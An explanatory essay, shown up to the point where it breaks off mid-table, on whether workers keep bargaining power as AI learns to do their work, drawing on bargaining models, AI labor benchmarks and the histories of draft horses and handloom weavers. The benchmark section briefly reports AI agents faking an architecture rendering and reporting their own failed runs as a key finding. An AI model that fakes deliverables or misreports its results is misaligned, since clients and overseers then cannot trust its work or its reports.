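# Do humans keep bargaining power when AI can do their work?

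## What is bargaining power, and what does a substitute do to it?

Most adults earn their income by selling their work, and their pay depends partly on what the buyer would lose without them. Economists call this bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if there were no deal. A hospital that needs six months to replace a surgical nurse will concede more to that nurse than to a clerk it could replace in a few days. Leverage is what a person or group can withhold or threaten. For most people it is mainly their work, but taxes, votes, capital and public order can also be leverage, and workers have at times used strikes to win political rights as well as pay.

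Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work people do. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that the better machines get at replacing workers, the more "economic and political bargaining power" those workers lose. That claim covers what workers earn, their share of all income, and what they can force others to concede, and one of these can rise while another falls.

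### One bargain, worked through

Suppose a job brings an employer $100 a day before wages, and the worker who does it could earn $40 a day elsewhere. That $40 is the worker's outside option, meaning what a side gets if the bargain fails. The employer has nobody else for the job, so its outside option is zero. Any wage between $40 and $100 beats no deal for both of them, which leaves $60 to divide. If they divide it equally, the wage is $70. The extra $30 is worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could get elsewhere.

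Now suppose the employer could get a machine that does the job equally well for $60 a day. If talks with the worker break down, the employer can switch to the machine and still keep $40 a day. A deal is therefore worth only $20 to the two of them together. The worker gets half of that, and the wage drops to $50. A cheaper machine lowers it further.

| Daily cost of the machine | Gain left to split | Wage | Worker rent |
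| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine exists | $60 | $70 | $30 |
| $60 | $20 | $50 | $10 |
| $45 | $5 | $42.50 | $2.50 |
| $40 | $0 | $40 | $0 |

When the machine costs $60 or $45, the employer still doesn't buy it. The worker does the same job, which still brings in $100 a day, and pay falls only because the employer has a better alternative (economists call this an automation threat). At $40, the worker has no bargaining power left. Below $40, the employer buys the machine and the worker takes the other job.

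The general rule is w = o + β(c − o), where w is the wage, o is the worker's outside option, and c is the cost of the cheapest replacement or the full value of the job, whichever is lower. The worker's share of the gain, c − o, is β, which is one half in this example. A tough negotiator or a strong union has a higher β. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the wage from $70 to $88 when there is no machine, but only from $50 to $56 when the machine costs $60. Once c has fallen to o, there is no gain to share, and the worker gets $40 whatever the value of β.

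The example holds the worker's outside option fixed at $40, which is probably its least realistic feature when applied to AI. A machine that can do only one job doesn't affect a worker's other prospects, but one that can do many jobs worsens them too. If the outside option falls to $20 and the machine costs $45, the wage is $32.50. Worker rent rises from $2.50 to $12.50 even though the worker is $10 a day poorer, so rent by itself is a poor guide to how well someone is doing.

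If the machine takes two months to install, an employer who can't agree on pay with the worker loses two months of output, so the worker can demand more to prevent that loss. Other people are substitutes too, so an unemployed rival who would take the job for $45 has the same effect on the wage as the $45 machine. But unlike a rival's wage, the machine's price can keep falling below what a person could live on.

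### When a group can raise its pay and keep its jobs

Many workers never haggle over pay. Where lots of employers compete for similar workers, the wage settles near the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. If a tenth picker adds $150 worth of apples a day to an orchard's harvest, the grower will not pay a tenth picker more than $150 a day, and rival growers will bid the wage up close to that. A single picker cannot get more by asking. All the pickers together can hold out for more, but growers will hire fewer of them at the higher wage.

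How many jobs they lose depends on four conditions that economists name after John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. Turned around from the list in UC Davis' *Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand*, they come to this. A group can raise its pay at little cost in jobs when:

- customers keep buying the product even if its price rises;
- employers cannot easily use something else in place of the group's work;
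- the alternatives get more expensive as employers buy more of them;
- the group's pay is a small part of total costs.

Economists measure the second condition with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If this elasticity is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of machines leads firms to use about 20% more machines per worker.

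Lecture notes from a fall 2024 course on MIT OpenCourseWare combine three of the conditions in one formula, labeled the fundamental law of factor demand. If the group raises its wage by 1%, employment falls by about (1 − s)σ + sη percent, where s is labor's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and η is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the product's price rises by 1%. The formula treats the price of machines as fixed, so it leaves out any protection workers get from the third condition.

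The effect of a raise depends heavily on σ. Suppose labor is 30% of costs and η is 1. If machines are poor replacements, with σ at 0.5, a 10% raise eliminates about 6.5% of the group's jobs, but its total pay still rises by roughly 3%. If σ is 3, the same raise eliminates about 24% of the jobs, and total pay falls by about 16%. A union therefore has more reason to strike for the raise when machines are poor replacements.

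AI changes the second condition most directly, since a system that can do more of a group's tasks raises σ. It also weakens the third. A company can run many copies of a trained model at once, limited mainly by compute, the computing capacity needed to run them. While compute is plentiful, employers can switch to AI without driving up its price. When compute is scarce, the switch raises the price of AI, which protects workers for a time. The first condition depends mostly on customers' tastes and on competing products. But AI can replace a firm's product as well as its workers, as when a customer has an AI draft a contract at home instead of hiring a law firm, so it probably erodes the first condition too in some trades.

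The fourth condition, that labor is a small share of costs, helps workers only in some cases. A small group of essential workers, such as an airline's pilots, can seem well placed to ask for more because their pay adds little to the final price. *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* explains that this rule is "not quite correct", because labor's share of costs interacts with the elasticity of substitution. A small share protects workers only while η is larger than σ, that is, while customers would react more strongly to a higher price than employers would to a higher wage. With σ at 0.5 and η at 1, a 10% raise eliminates 6.5% of jobs if labor is 30% of costs, but 5.5% if labor is 10% of costs. With σ at 3 and η still at 1, the same drop in labor's share increases the loss from 24% to 28%. So a good enough substitute could make being a minor expense a disadvantage for a small, specialized group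 that has long relied on it.

### Perfect and imperfect substitutes

A perfect substitute replaces another input at the same fixed rate in every task, as one power station's electricity replaces another's. The elasticity of substitution is then infinite, and employers choose between the two on price alone. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), an essay skeptical of mass obsolescence, concedes that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labor, employers would use it for everything if it had any cost advantage. The dispute is over whether AI is a perfect substitute.

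Almost every substitute so far has been imperfect, because a job consists of many tasks. In 2022, Brynjolfsson gave the example of radiologists. AI could perhaps read mammograms better than they did, but their job included twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. In research published in 2018, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Today's systems can do far more, so that measurement is out of date, but a machine can still be a near-perfect substitute in one task and useless in the next.

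An imperfect substitute can even increase the demand for workers. When machines get cheaper, employers replace some people with them (the substitution effect). But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more of everything that goes into it, including people (the scale effect). According to the MIT notes, the net effect of a 1% fall in the price of machines is to change employment by (1 − s)(η − σ) percent. With the numbers used above and σ at 0.5, machines that are 10% cheaper add about 3.5% to employment. With σ at 3, they remove about 14%. Whether η or σ is larger therefore determines both whether cheaper machines create jobs and whether being a small part of costs helps a group keep its bargaining power.

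A machine that can do a task may also not do it more cheaply than a person. If a machine could do the $100 job for $150 a day, the wage would stay at $70. The machine's cost also has to include its failures. Economic Forces calls this the cost per unit that actually works, and notes that in surgery, aviation or structural engineering, one error can do far more damage than the cheaper method saves.

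### Higher pay with less leverage

Labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners of capital, land or other assets. If $60 of every $100 earned in a country goes to pay, its labor share is 60%. A falling labor share doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer or that employers need them less, though people often treat it as proof. As Economic Forces points out, total income can grow faster than labor's share of it shrinks, in which case demand for workers rises even as their share falls.

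The earlier bargain can also show that the three outcomes need not move together. Suppose better equipment raises what the job brings in from $100 to $200 a day. The wider economy also prospers, so the worker could now get $70 elsewhere, and a machine could take over the whole job for $80. The equal split puts the wage at $75, which is $5 more than before the machine. But pay has fallen from 70% of what the job brings in to 37.5%. The employer can also ignore the worker much more easily, because it would lose only $5 a day if the worker walked out, down from $30.

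Brynjolfsson's argument in *The Turing Trap* is mainly about that last number. He draws on incomplete contracts theory, which studies agreements too complex to write down in full. In that theory, a person who controls an asset that a business cannot do without earns more and has a say in its decisions. Historically, Brynjolfsson says, most economically valuable knowledge was in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, and no one person could hold more than a small part of it. This spread power among many people. When knowledge moves into software, a company can own, transfer and concentrate it, so power shifts to the company.

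He grants that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But he worries that the people living on that share would be "in a weak bargaining position" if those who control the technology later chose to take it away. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on that part of the deal once they had gained power. The trap of his title is a stable state in which people without power have no way to improve their situation. He named it after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human.

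Brynjolfsson thinks this outcome is avoidable, because AI can also be a complement, a tool that makes a person's work worth more. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and Brynjolfsson credits such tools for most of the more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820. He wants governments to stop favoring replacement, as the US tax code does by taxing wages more than capital gains. In 2021, the top federal rates were 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

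Brynjolfsson's argument is weakest in separating complements from substitutes, which he admits in a note is "trickier in practice" than in theory. A bulldozer complements its driver but substitutes for a crew with shovels. Being needed may also not be enough. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarizing research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on early industrial Britain, concludes that technology raises wages when it creates new tasks or new demand and workers also have enough power to claim part of the gains. Brynjolfsson's political claim, that influence over governments also rests on being needed, requires separate evidence, since people who lose their leverage at work may still have votes.

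### How much paid work AI can do now

Where real workers fall in the table of falling wages depends on what work AI can do well enough to satisfy a paying customer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, received the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's.

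In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic released the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

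That is a very fast rise, but 41.3% of these projects is not the same as 41.3% of paid work. The index leaves out physical labor, client-facing work such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team. Every project also comes with a complete brief, whereas finding out what the client wants is a good part of many jobs.

The score also doesn't show whether AI does the work more cheaply. Mazeika and colleagues measure that separately with autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of all 240 projects falls when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. If an AI attempt fails, autoflation counts the human price but omits what the client spent on the attempt. Real clients pay for both, so a client who tries AI first and hires a person whenever it fails saves money only if an attempt costs less than the success rate times the human price. For a $200 project and a 15.8% success rate,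 that limit is about $32. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is about $83 for a $200 project and about $261 for a project at the average price of $633.

Someone also has to check the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only a judge who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

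AI's early successes were concentrated in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data charts. A client who knows this can send those jobs to AI and the rest to people, instead of relying on the average success rate. A freelance sound editor may already be competing with the $45 machine, while a freelance architect is not. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer, so long projects don't protect freelancers.

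Ordinary employment looks harder to replace than freelance projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that staff regularly do at their research organization, Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of its runs to return no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and again found that none met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the first test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. Jobs may well erode in this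 way, as employees keep their positions but lose individual tasks to AI.

AI's test results don't show how clients spend their money. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. This fits the idea that AI complements human work, at least for freelancers who can use it. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because project budgets don't include the jobs that clients have stopped posting.

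## What happened to horses when engines could do their work?

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1900. By 1960 about 3 million were left on its farms, because cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. Economists have debated since at least 1979 whether the same could happen to human workers.

A horse can't turn down a job or hold out for better terms, and its owner keeps whatever its work earns beyond its upkeep. So the history of horses is evidence about demand, meaning what buyers will pay for a kind of work once a machine can do it, but much weaker evidence about bargaining power. A horse's closest equivalent to a minimum wage is its subsistence cost, the cost of keeping a horse or a worker alive and able to work.

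### Canals and railways made more work for horses

For a long time, people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by an economist, describes an early case in England, where the great age of canal building began around 1750. A horse towing a barge could move about 50 times as much cargo as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. It's hard to say whether the canal routes ended up employing more horses, but demand for horses across the country held steady or grew.

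Railways were a more direct threat. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833 only one did. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831, and the prediction was correct for routes like that one. But trains only ran between stations, and horses still carried people and freight to and from them. The number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

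Railways replaced horses on long routes but increased the demand for them on short ones, and the growth in local traffic outweighed the loss of the coaches. Total demand for a kind of labor can rise while one group loses its work, as happened to coach owners on the Liverpool road.

### Engines took over the rest, one task at a time

Published counts of American horses don't all cover the same animals. The table combines figures from Economic Forces with those of two other works. One is by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. The other is by Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

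| Year | Number | Animals counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1840 | 4.3 million | "Horse population", not defined further | Economic Forces |
| 1900 | More than 21 million | Horses and mules | Brynjolfsson and McAfee |
| 1918 | 26.7 million (peak) | Horses and mules on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1923 | 20.7 million (peak) | Farm horses and mules aged three or older | Olmstead and Rhode |
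| 1960 | Just under 3 million | Horses and mules on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 89% between 1918 and 1960. These are the safest years to compare because both counts include all horses and mules on farms. Horses in towns and mines disappeared much faster. The number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

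Farms took longer to replace horses because early tractors could do only some of the work. The first gasoline models were huge machines that could plow a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. In 1915 the manufacturer International Harvester still told farmers in a sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The Farmall of 1924 could drive between crop rows, and it had a power take-off, a shaft that drives the implement the tractor is towing. Rubber tires, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. Gross, another economist who studied the tractor, found that its use stayed limited until it could do a wider range of work.

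In 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19% had both, fewer than 5% had only a tractor, and 24% had neither. Farms with only tractors did not outnumber farms with only horses or mules until 1954, when the shares were 38% and 17%.

The share of farms with tractors understates how fast the change was, because large farms bought tractors first. Tractors accounted for 11% of the pulling power available on farms in 1920 and about 65% in 1940, when most farms still had no tractor.

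### Prices and breeding fell first

Horse prices fell, which helped horses compete with engines. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the lower prices slowed the spread of the tractor, especially in the South.

Horse prices also fell in places that had hardly any tractors. In 1925 only 1.3% of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had one, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities were getting rid of animals, which competed with southern ones in the same national market. Caterpillar's dealers in California even shipped the horses they took in trade to the South, to keep them off the local market. Workers could lose bargaining power in the same way if people who had lost their jobs to AI applied for jobs that AI could not yet do.

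When the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one, breeders responded within a few years by producing fewer colts. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by roughly 7% to 9%. By 1931 the US Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders produced only half of the 1.3 million colts a year that farms needed to maintain their herds. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

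Horse numbers fell mostly because people bred fewer of them. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6%. That share rose later in the decade but never reached half. These figures exclude slaughter elsewhere. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low rate of slaughter partly to farmers' attachment to their animals. Many horses lived on in some comfort after they stopped being useful, but only because their owners chose to keep them.

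### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer fears about automation with the law of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than a rival would. Even a worker who is worse than the rival at every task has a comparative advantage in something. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues drew on this law to argue that most workers would still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy.

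*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests the argument on a farm. In one day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons moved one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in plowing.

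Suppose the farmer has one of each and 3 acres to plow, and can sell any spare hauling.

| What the horse does | Acres plowed | Ton-miles left to sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 20 |
| Hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Plows 1 acre | 3 | 30 |

The horse's best job is plowing, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles a day. If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $2 a day. If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer keeps it. But if the price of hauling falls to 12 cents, the horse adds only $1.20 a day, and the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in plowing.

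The price of hauling is likely to fall because manufacturers can build more tractors. Say a tractor costs $6 a day, including fuel, repairs and the purchase price spread over its life. Competition will then push the price of hauling toward $6 divided by 50, or 12 cents. The tractor's cost also limits the price of plowing. A horse plows an acre in a day and a tractor does it in a fifth of a day, so nobody will pay more than $1.20 an acre.

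Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, while the cost of a tractor limits what that job can pay. The limit has little effect while tractors are scarce, much as a shortage of compute can protect workers from AI for a time. Once anyone can buy another tractor, the limit holds down the job's pay.

### The puzzle of cheaper feed

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Engines replaced horses despite the cheaper feed. A horse could pull as much in 1930 as in 1910, so the value of its work must have fallen faster than the cost of its upkeep.

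One tentative explanation for why tractors replaced horses is that feed was only part of a horse's upkeep. A horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and much of the farmer's time, and tractors made none of these cheaper. There is good evidence on the farmer's time. According to Olmstead and Rhode, American farms spent 760 million fewer hours caring for draft animals in 1944 than in the years around 1920. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2013) uses an economic model of the switch to tractors and finds that wages mattered a lot. Real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made horses expensive to use because they required so much human work. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s.

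Manuelli and Seshadri disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about how much horse prices mattered. When they held horse prices at the 1910 level, their model's results hardly changed, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But the model assumes that farmers could rent any input they wanted. Real farmers were often short of cash and credit, so low horse prices probably influenced them more than the model suggests. In both accounts, cheap feed at most delayed the adoption of tractors.

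People might do better than horses did, since AI could lower the cost of many more things than tractors did, including medical care and housing. People whose wages fall can still live decently if prices fall faster. The danger is in goods that people need and machines can also use, such as land and energy. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules. By 1960 they used 5 million, and the rest was free to grow food and fiber for people.

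### Leontief's comparison and its long failure

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. Later writers disagree about when he first made it. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates it to 1966, though the only work of his that it cites is from 1982. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, puts it around 1981, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee say 1983. It was in print by 1979 in Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, adapted from his testimony to Congress. He returned to it several times in 1983, telling Time magazine that human workers "will go the way of the horse" (*The New Economy*).

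Leontief's fullest version of the comparison between workers and horses is a chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that any worker who follows specific instructions could in principle lose the job to a machine, and that such a worker was no more guaranteed other work than horses had been. Accepting lower pay would only delay the loss. A farmer could have put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats, but tractors kept improving, and horses needed a minimum amount of food. Leontief thought there was a similar limit to how low wages could go.

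Leontief's forecast failed for decades. In September 1982, when the US unemployment rate was above 10%, he described unemployment as rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate later spent several long periods at 5.5% or below. The blog's explanation is that Leontief wrote very little about how technology creates new industries and new things to buy. He saw that spending was moving toward services, but he expected computers to automate services faster than they grew. The blog argues that the damage was greater inequality and fewer opportunities for less-skilled workers, while jobs overall remained plentiful.

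The failure is good evidence against predicting mass unemployment every time machines take over some tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the new tasks. Computers in 1983 were closer to the railway than to the tractor, because they replaced people at particular jobs and left plenty of others. Someone who predicted in 1831 that working horses would disappear would have seemed wrong for the rest of the century.

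### Tabarrok's reasons why people are different

In January 2025, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok revived the optimistic case in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025). He argued that because of comparative advantage, people would still have valuable work even if AI could do every task. As his main precedent, he cited the past three centuries, when population growth and better transport forced less-skilled workers to compete with many millions of people who were better than them at everything, and the less-skilled workers' incomes still rose.

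Readers asked why comparative advantage hadn't saved the horses. One pointed out that it guarantees a person work, but not work that pays enough to eat. Another added that AI can undercut people without being free, as long as it is plentiful and costs less than keeping a person alive. Tabarrok's precedent can't settle this, because the highly skilled rivals in it were also humans, who had to eat and took about twenty years each to raise.

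Tabarrok then took on the horses directly and gave three reasons why people would fare better.

**Imperfect substitution.** Tabarrok argued that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so people can specialize where their disadvantage is smallest. That is a fair description of AI so far, but he overstates the contrast with horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticity of substitution between tractor work and horse work at about 5.5, which is high but far from perfect. Horses could also do things engines couldn't, such as feed themselves on pasture, reproduce, and find their own way home. Engines still replaced them because manufacturers could build engines for any job where engines were even slightly cheaper. AI is even easier to copy. One critic estimated that a new human worker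 takes about twenty years and $300,000 to produce, and a new copy of an AI about twenty minutes. A person's advantage in a task has to be large enough to make up for that difference, and imperfect substitution alone doesn't ensure that it will be. Tabarrok conceded that AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than human productivity rises.

**Tools.** People, unlike horses, can drive tractors, and Tabarrok expects new technology to keep making human work more productive. This is probably his strongest point, though horses also benefited from some technology, such as canals. The tractor made each remaining farmer far more productive, but Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had also eliminated the need for about 1.7 million farm workers. Many of them could leave for jobs elsewhere that tractors couldn't do.

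Tools also cost money, which investors could spend on machines that need no worker. In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of that choice. Total output is A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r. The first term is what L workers produce with equipment K_h, and the second is what fully automated capital K_r produces. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is, and α is labor's share of the output that workers produce, usually about two-thirds. As automated capital improves, investors move money into it until both kinds of capital earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. With α at two-thirds, wages fall unless A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r. If A_h grows 2% a year and A_r grows 10%, wages fall about 2% a year and eventually drop below subsistence. If A_h grows 4% instead, wages rise. So people's ability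 to use tools protects their wages only if tools for people keep improving fast enough.

People own the machines, and Tabarrok expects the owners to spend much of their gains on things that other people make. Horses owned nothing, and the savings from tractors went mostly to goods that horses couldn't supply. His argument depends on lasting demand for human-made goods and on owners keeping control of their AI. It also does little for people who own nothing and still have to earn enough to live on. Leontief made a similar argument about ownership in 1982. He described an Iowa farm family that worked fewer hours than it had fifty years earlier, perhaps for lower total wages, but lived much better because it owned the machinery. Conversable Economist points out that he left out the roughly 90% of the family's neighbors who had quit farming.

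### Horses could not vote, but their owners could

Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the horse comparison more seriously than most economists. They accepted that demand for human labor might decline overall, even though people will always want some things only other people can provide. In 2015 they thought machines were unlikely to replace human labor within a decade, and they were right, though scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast since late 2025.

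Their main reply was that people can own capital, vote for a share of the wealth, and revolt if the government ignores them. Their example was Alaska, where voters approved a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenue. The 2014 dividend was $1,884 per resident.

They were unfair to write that Leontief had missed such differences. He wrote in 1979 that people "are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He expected people to use their votes to get shorter working hours and income support. But none of these writers showed that people's votes still have power after their work has lost its value.

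Horses had human advocates. Ellenberg (2007), in *Mule South to Tractor South*, describes an early twentieth-century clash between advocates of tractors and of draft animals. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once grown their own feed now had to buy fuel and machinery. Olmstead and Rhode think the complaint was exaggerated. Tractors accounted for only about 6% of farmers' production and living expenses in 1955, but a figure from that year can't establish what caused bankruptcies in the early 1920s.

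Horse advocates also tried to make the animals cheaper to use. According to the Small Farmer's Journal's introduction to a reprint of the USDA's *Better Use of Man Labor on the Farm* (1918), by the 1940s the association and Wayne Dinsmore were promoting teams of 6 to 30 animals so that one person could work more land. This was a sensible response to rising wages. In an old newspaper item, *Four-Footed Servitors Still Valued on Farm*, Dinsmore predicted that horses and mules would regain first place in the esteem of good farmers.

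The campaign seems to have aimed mainly at persuading farmers, and it had no obvious effect on the outcome. Olmstead and Rhode describe state laws that regulated horse breeding, but none that held back tractors. One likely reason is that the farmers who owned most of the horses also stood to gain from tractors, since they could sell the team and buy a machine. Breeders had more to lose, but many of them left the business. By the mid-1920s, six major breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks as they'd had ten years earlier. Workers have more reason to fight a machine than horse owners did, unless they own the machine themselves.

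## What happened to the handloom weavers when power looms arrived?

Handloom weavers made cloth by hand, usually at home, from yarn that a merchant supplied. Britain's cotton trade had about 240,000 of them in 1820 and about 3,000 in 1862. Unlike horses, they could strike, petition Parliament and look for other work, so their history is evidence about bargaining power as well as demand for their labor.

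### High pay made the power loom worth building

Machines took over spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, before they took over weaving. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but only people could weave it, so merchants competed for weavers.

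*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes the golden age for weavers that followed. In 1768 a weaver and a building laborer near Manchester had earned about the same. By the early nineteenth century weavers earned two or three times as much as laborers, and about one British man in ten wove cotton. Much of that extra pay was worker rent, which weavers received because their skill was scarce.

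It also gave inventors a reason to replace them. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, began work on a power loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better design in 1803, but it averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. Mills could still profit from it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine, which stiffened the yarn in advance, let one woman with an assistant run two looms.

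Allen reconstructed the costs of a 100-loom mill at the prices of 1800 to 1814 and worked out how fast a loom had to run to be worth buying. At the pay weavers actually received, it had to run at about 38 picks a minute, close to what Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, cloth would have been about 11% cheaper and the loom would have needed to run at about 64 picks a minute. Manufacturers took almost twenty more years to reach that speed, and they learned a lot in that time from running the slower looms. Allen concludes that without the golden age, the power loom might never have been developed.

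Evidence from Ireland gives some support to the idea that low wages delayed the use of power looms. Power looms could weave linen after small changes, yet in the 1840s weavers in Ulster still made it by hand for about a shilling a day. Manufacturers there brought in power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the number of workers and wages had risen.

Allen's argument explains when power looms became profitable better than it explains why anyone tried to build them, since Cartwright started about a decade before weavers' best years. Low pay didn't protect workers from being replaced by machines either. Allen had given a similar explanation for the spinning machines, but in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider found from account books and other records that hand spinners had earned little, with no substantial rise before the machines came. Allen replied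 that many of them worked only part of the time, but Humphries and Schneider reject this argument in *Response to Allen*.

### Pay fell before most of the machines arrived

The figures below come from Acemoglu and Johnson, who take them from a statistical study published in 1910. Pay is in shillings a week, not adjusted for changes in prices.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
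| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 20 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 8.25 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 6.25 (in 1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Between 1806 and 1820 a weaver's pay fell by 59%, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 10 shillings. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820. Some of this evidence came from weavers who were asking for help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

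Acemoglu and Johnson connect the collapse with the spread of the power loom, but judging by their own numbers, this can't have been the main cause before 1820. Britain had about 14,150 power looms that year, each running at roughly the speed of a handloom but for a longer day. Together they could do the work of perhaps 20,000 handloom weavers, less than a tenth of the total. Weavers were already complaining to Parliament about very low pay in 1808, when cotton mills employed hardly any weavers.

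At first, overcrowding probably hurt the weavers more than power looms did. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, the golden age had attracted people to it, and the trade had no way of keeping newcomers out. The number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820. Power looms mattered far more after 1820, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them.

Allen's estimates of loom speed show how gradual the improvement was.

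| Loom | Average picks per minute | Compared with a good handloom weaver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horrocks's loom, 1803 | 35 | 0.5 times |
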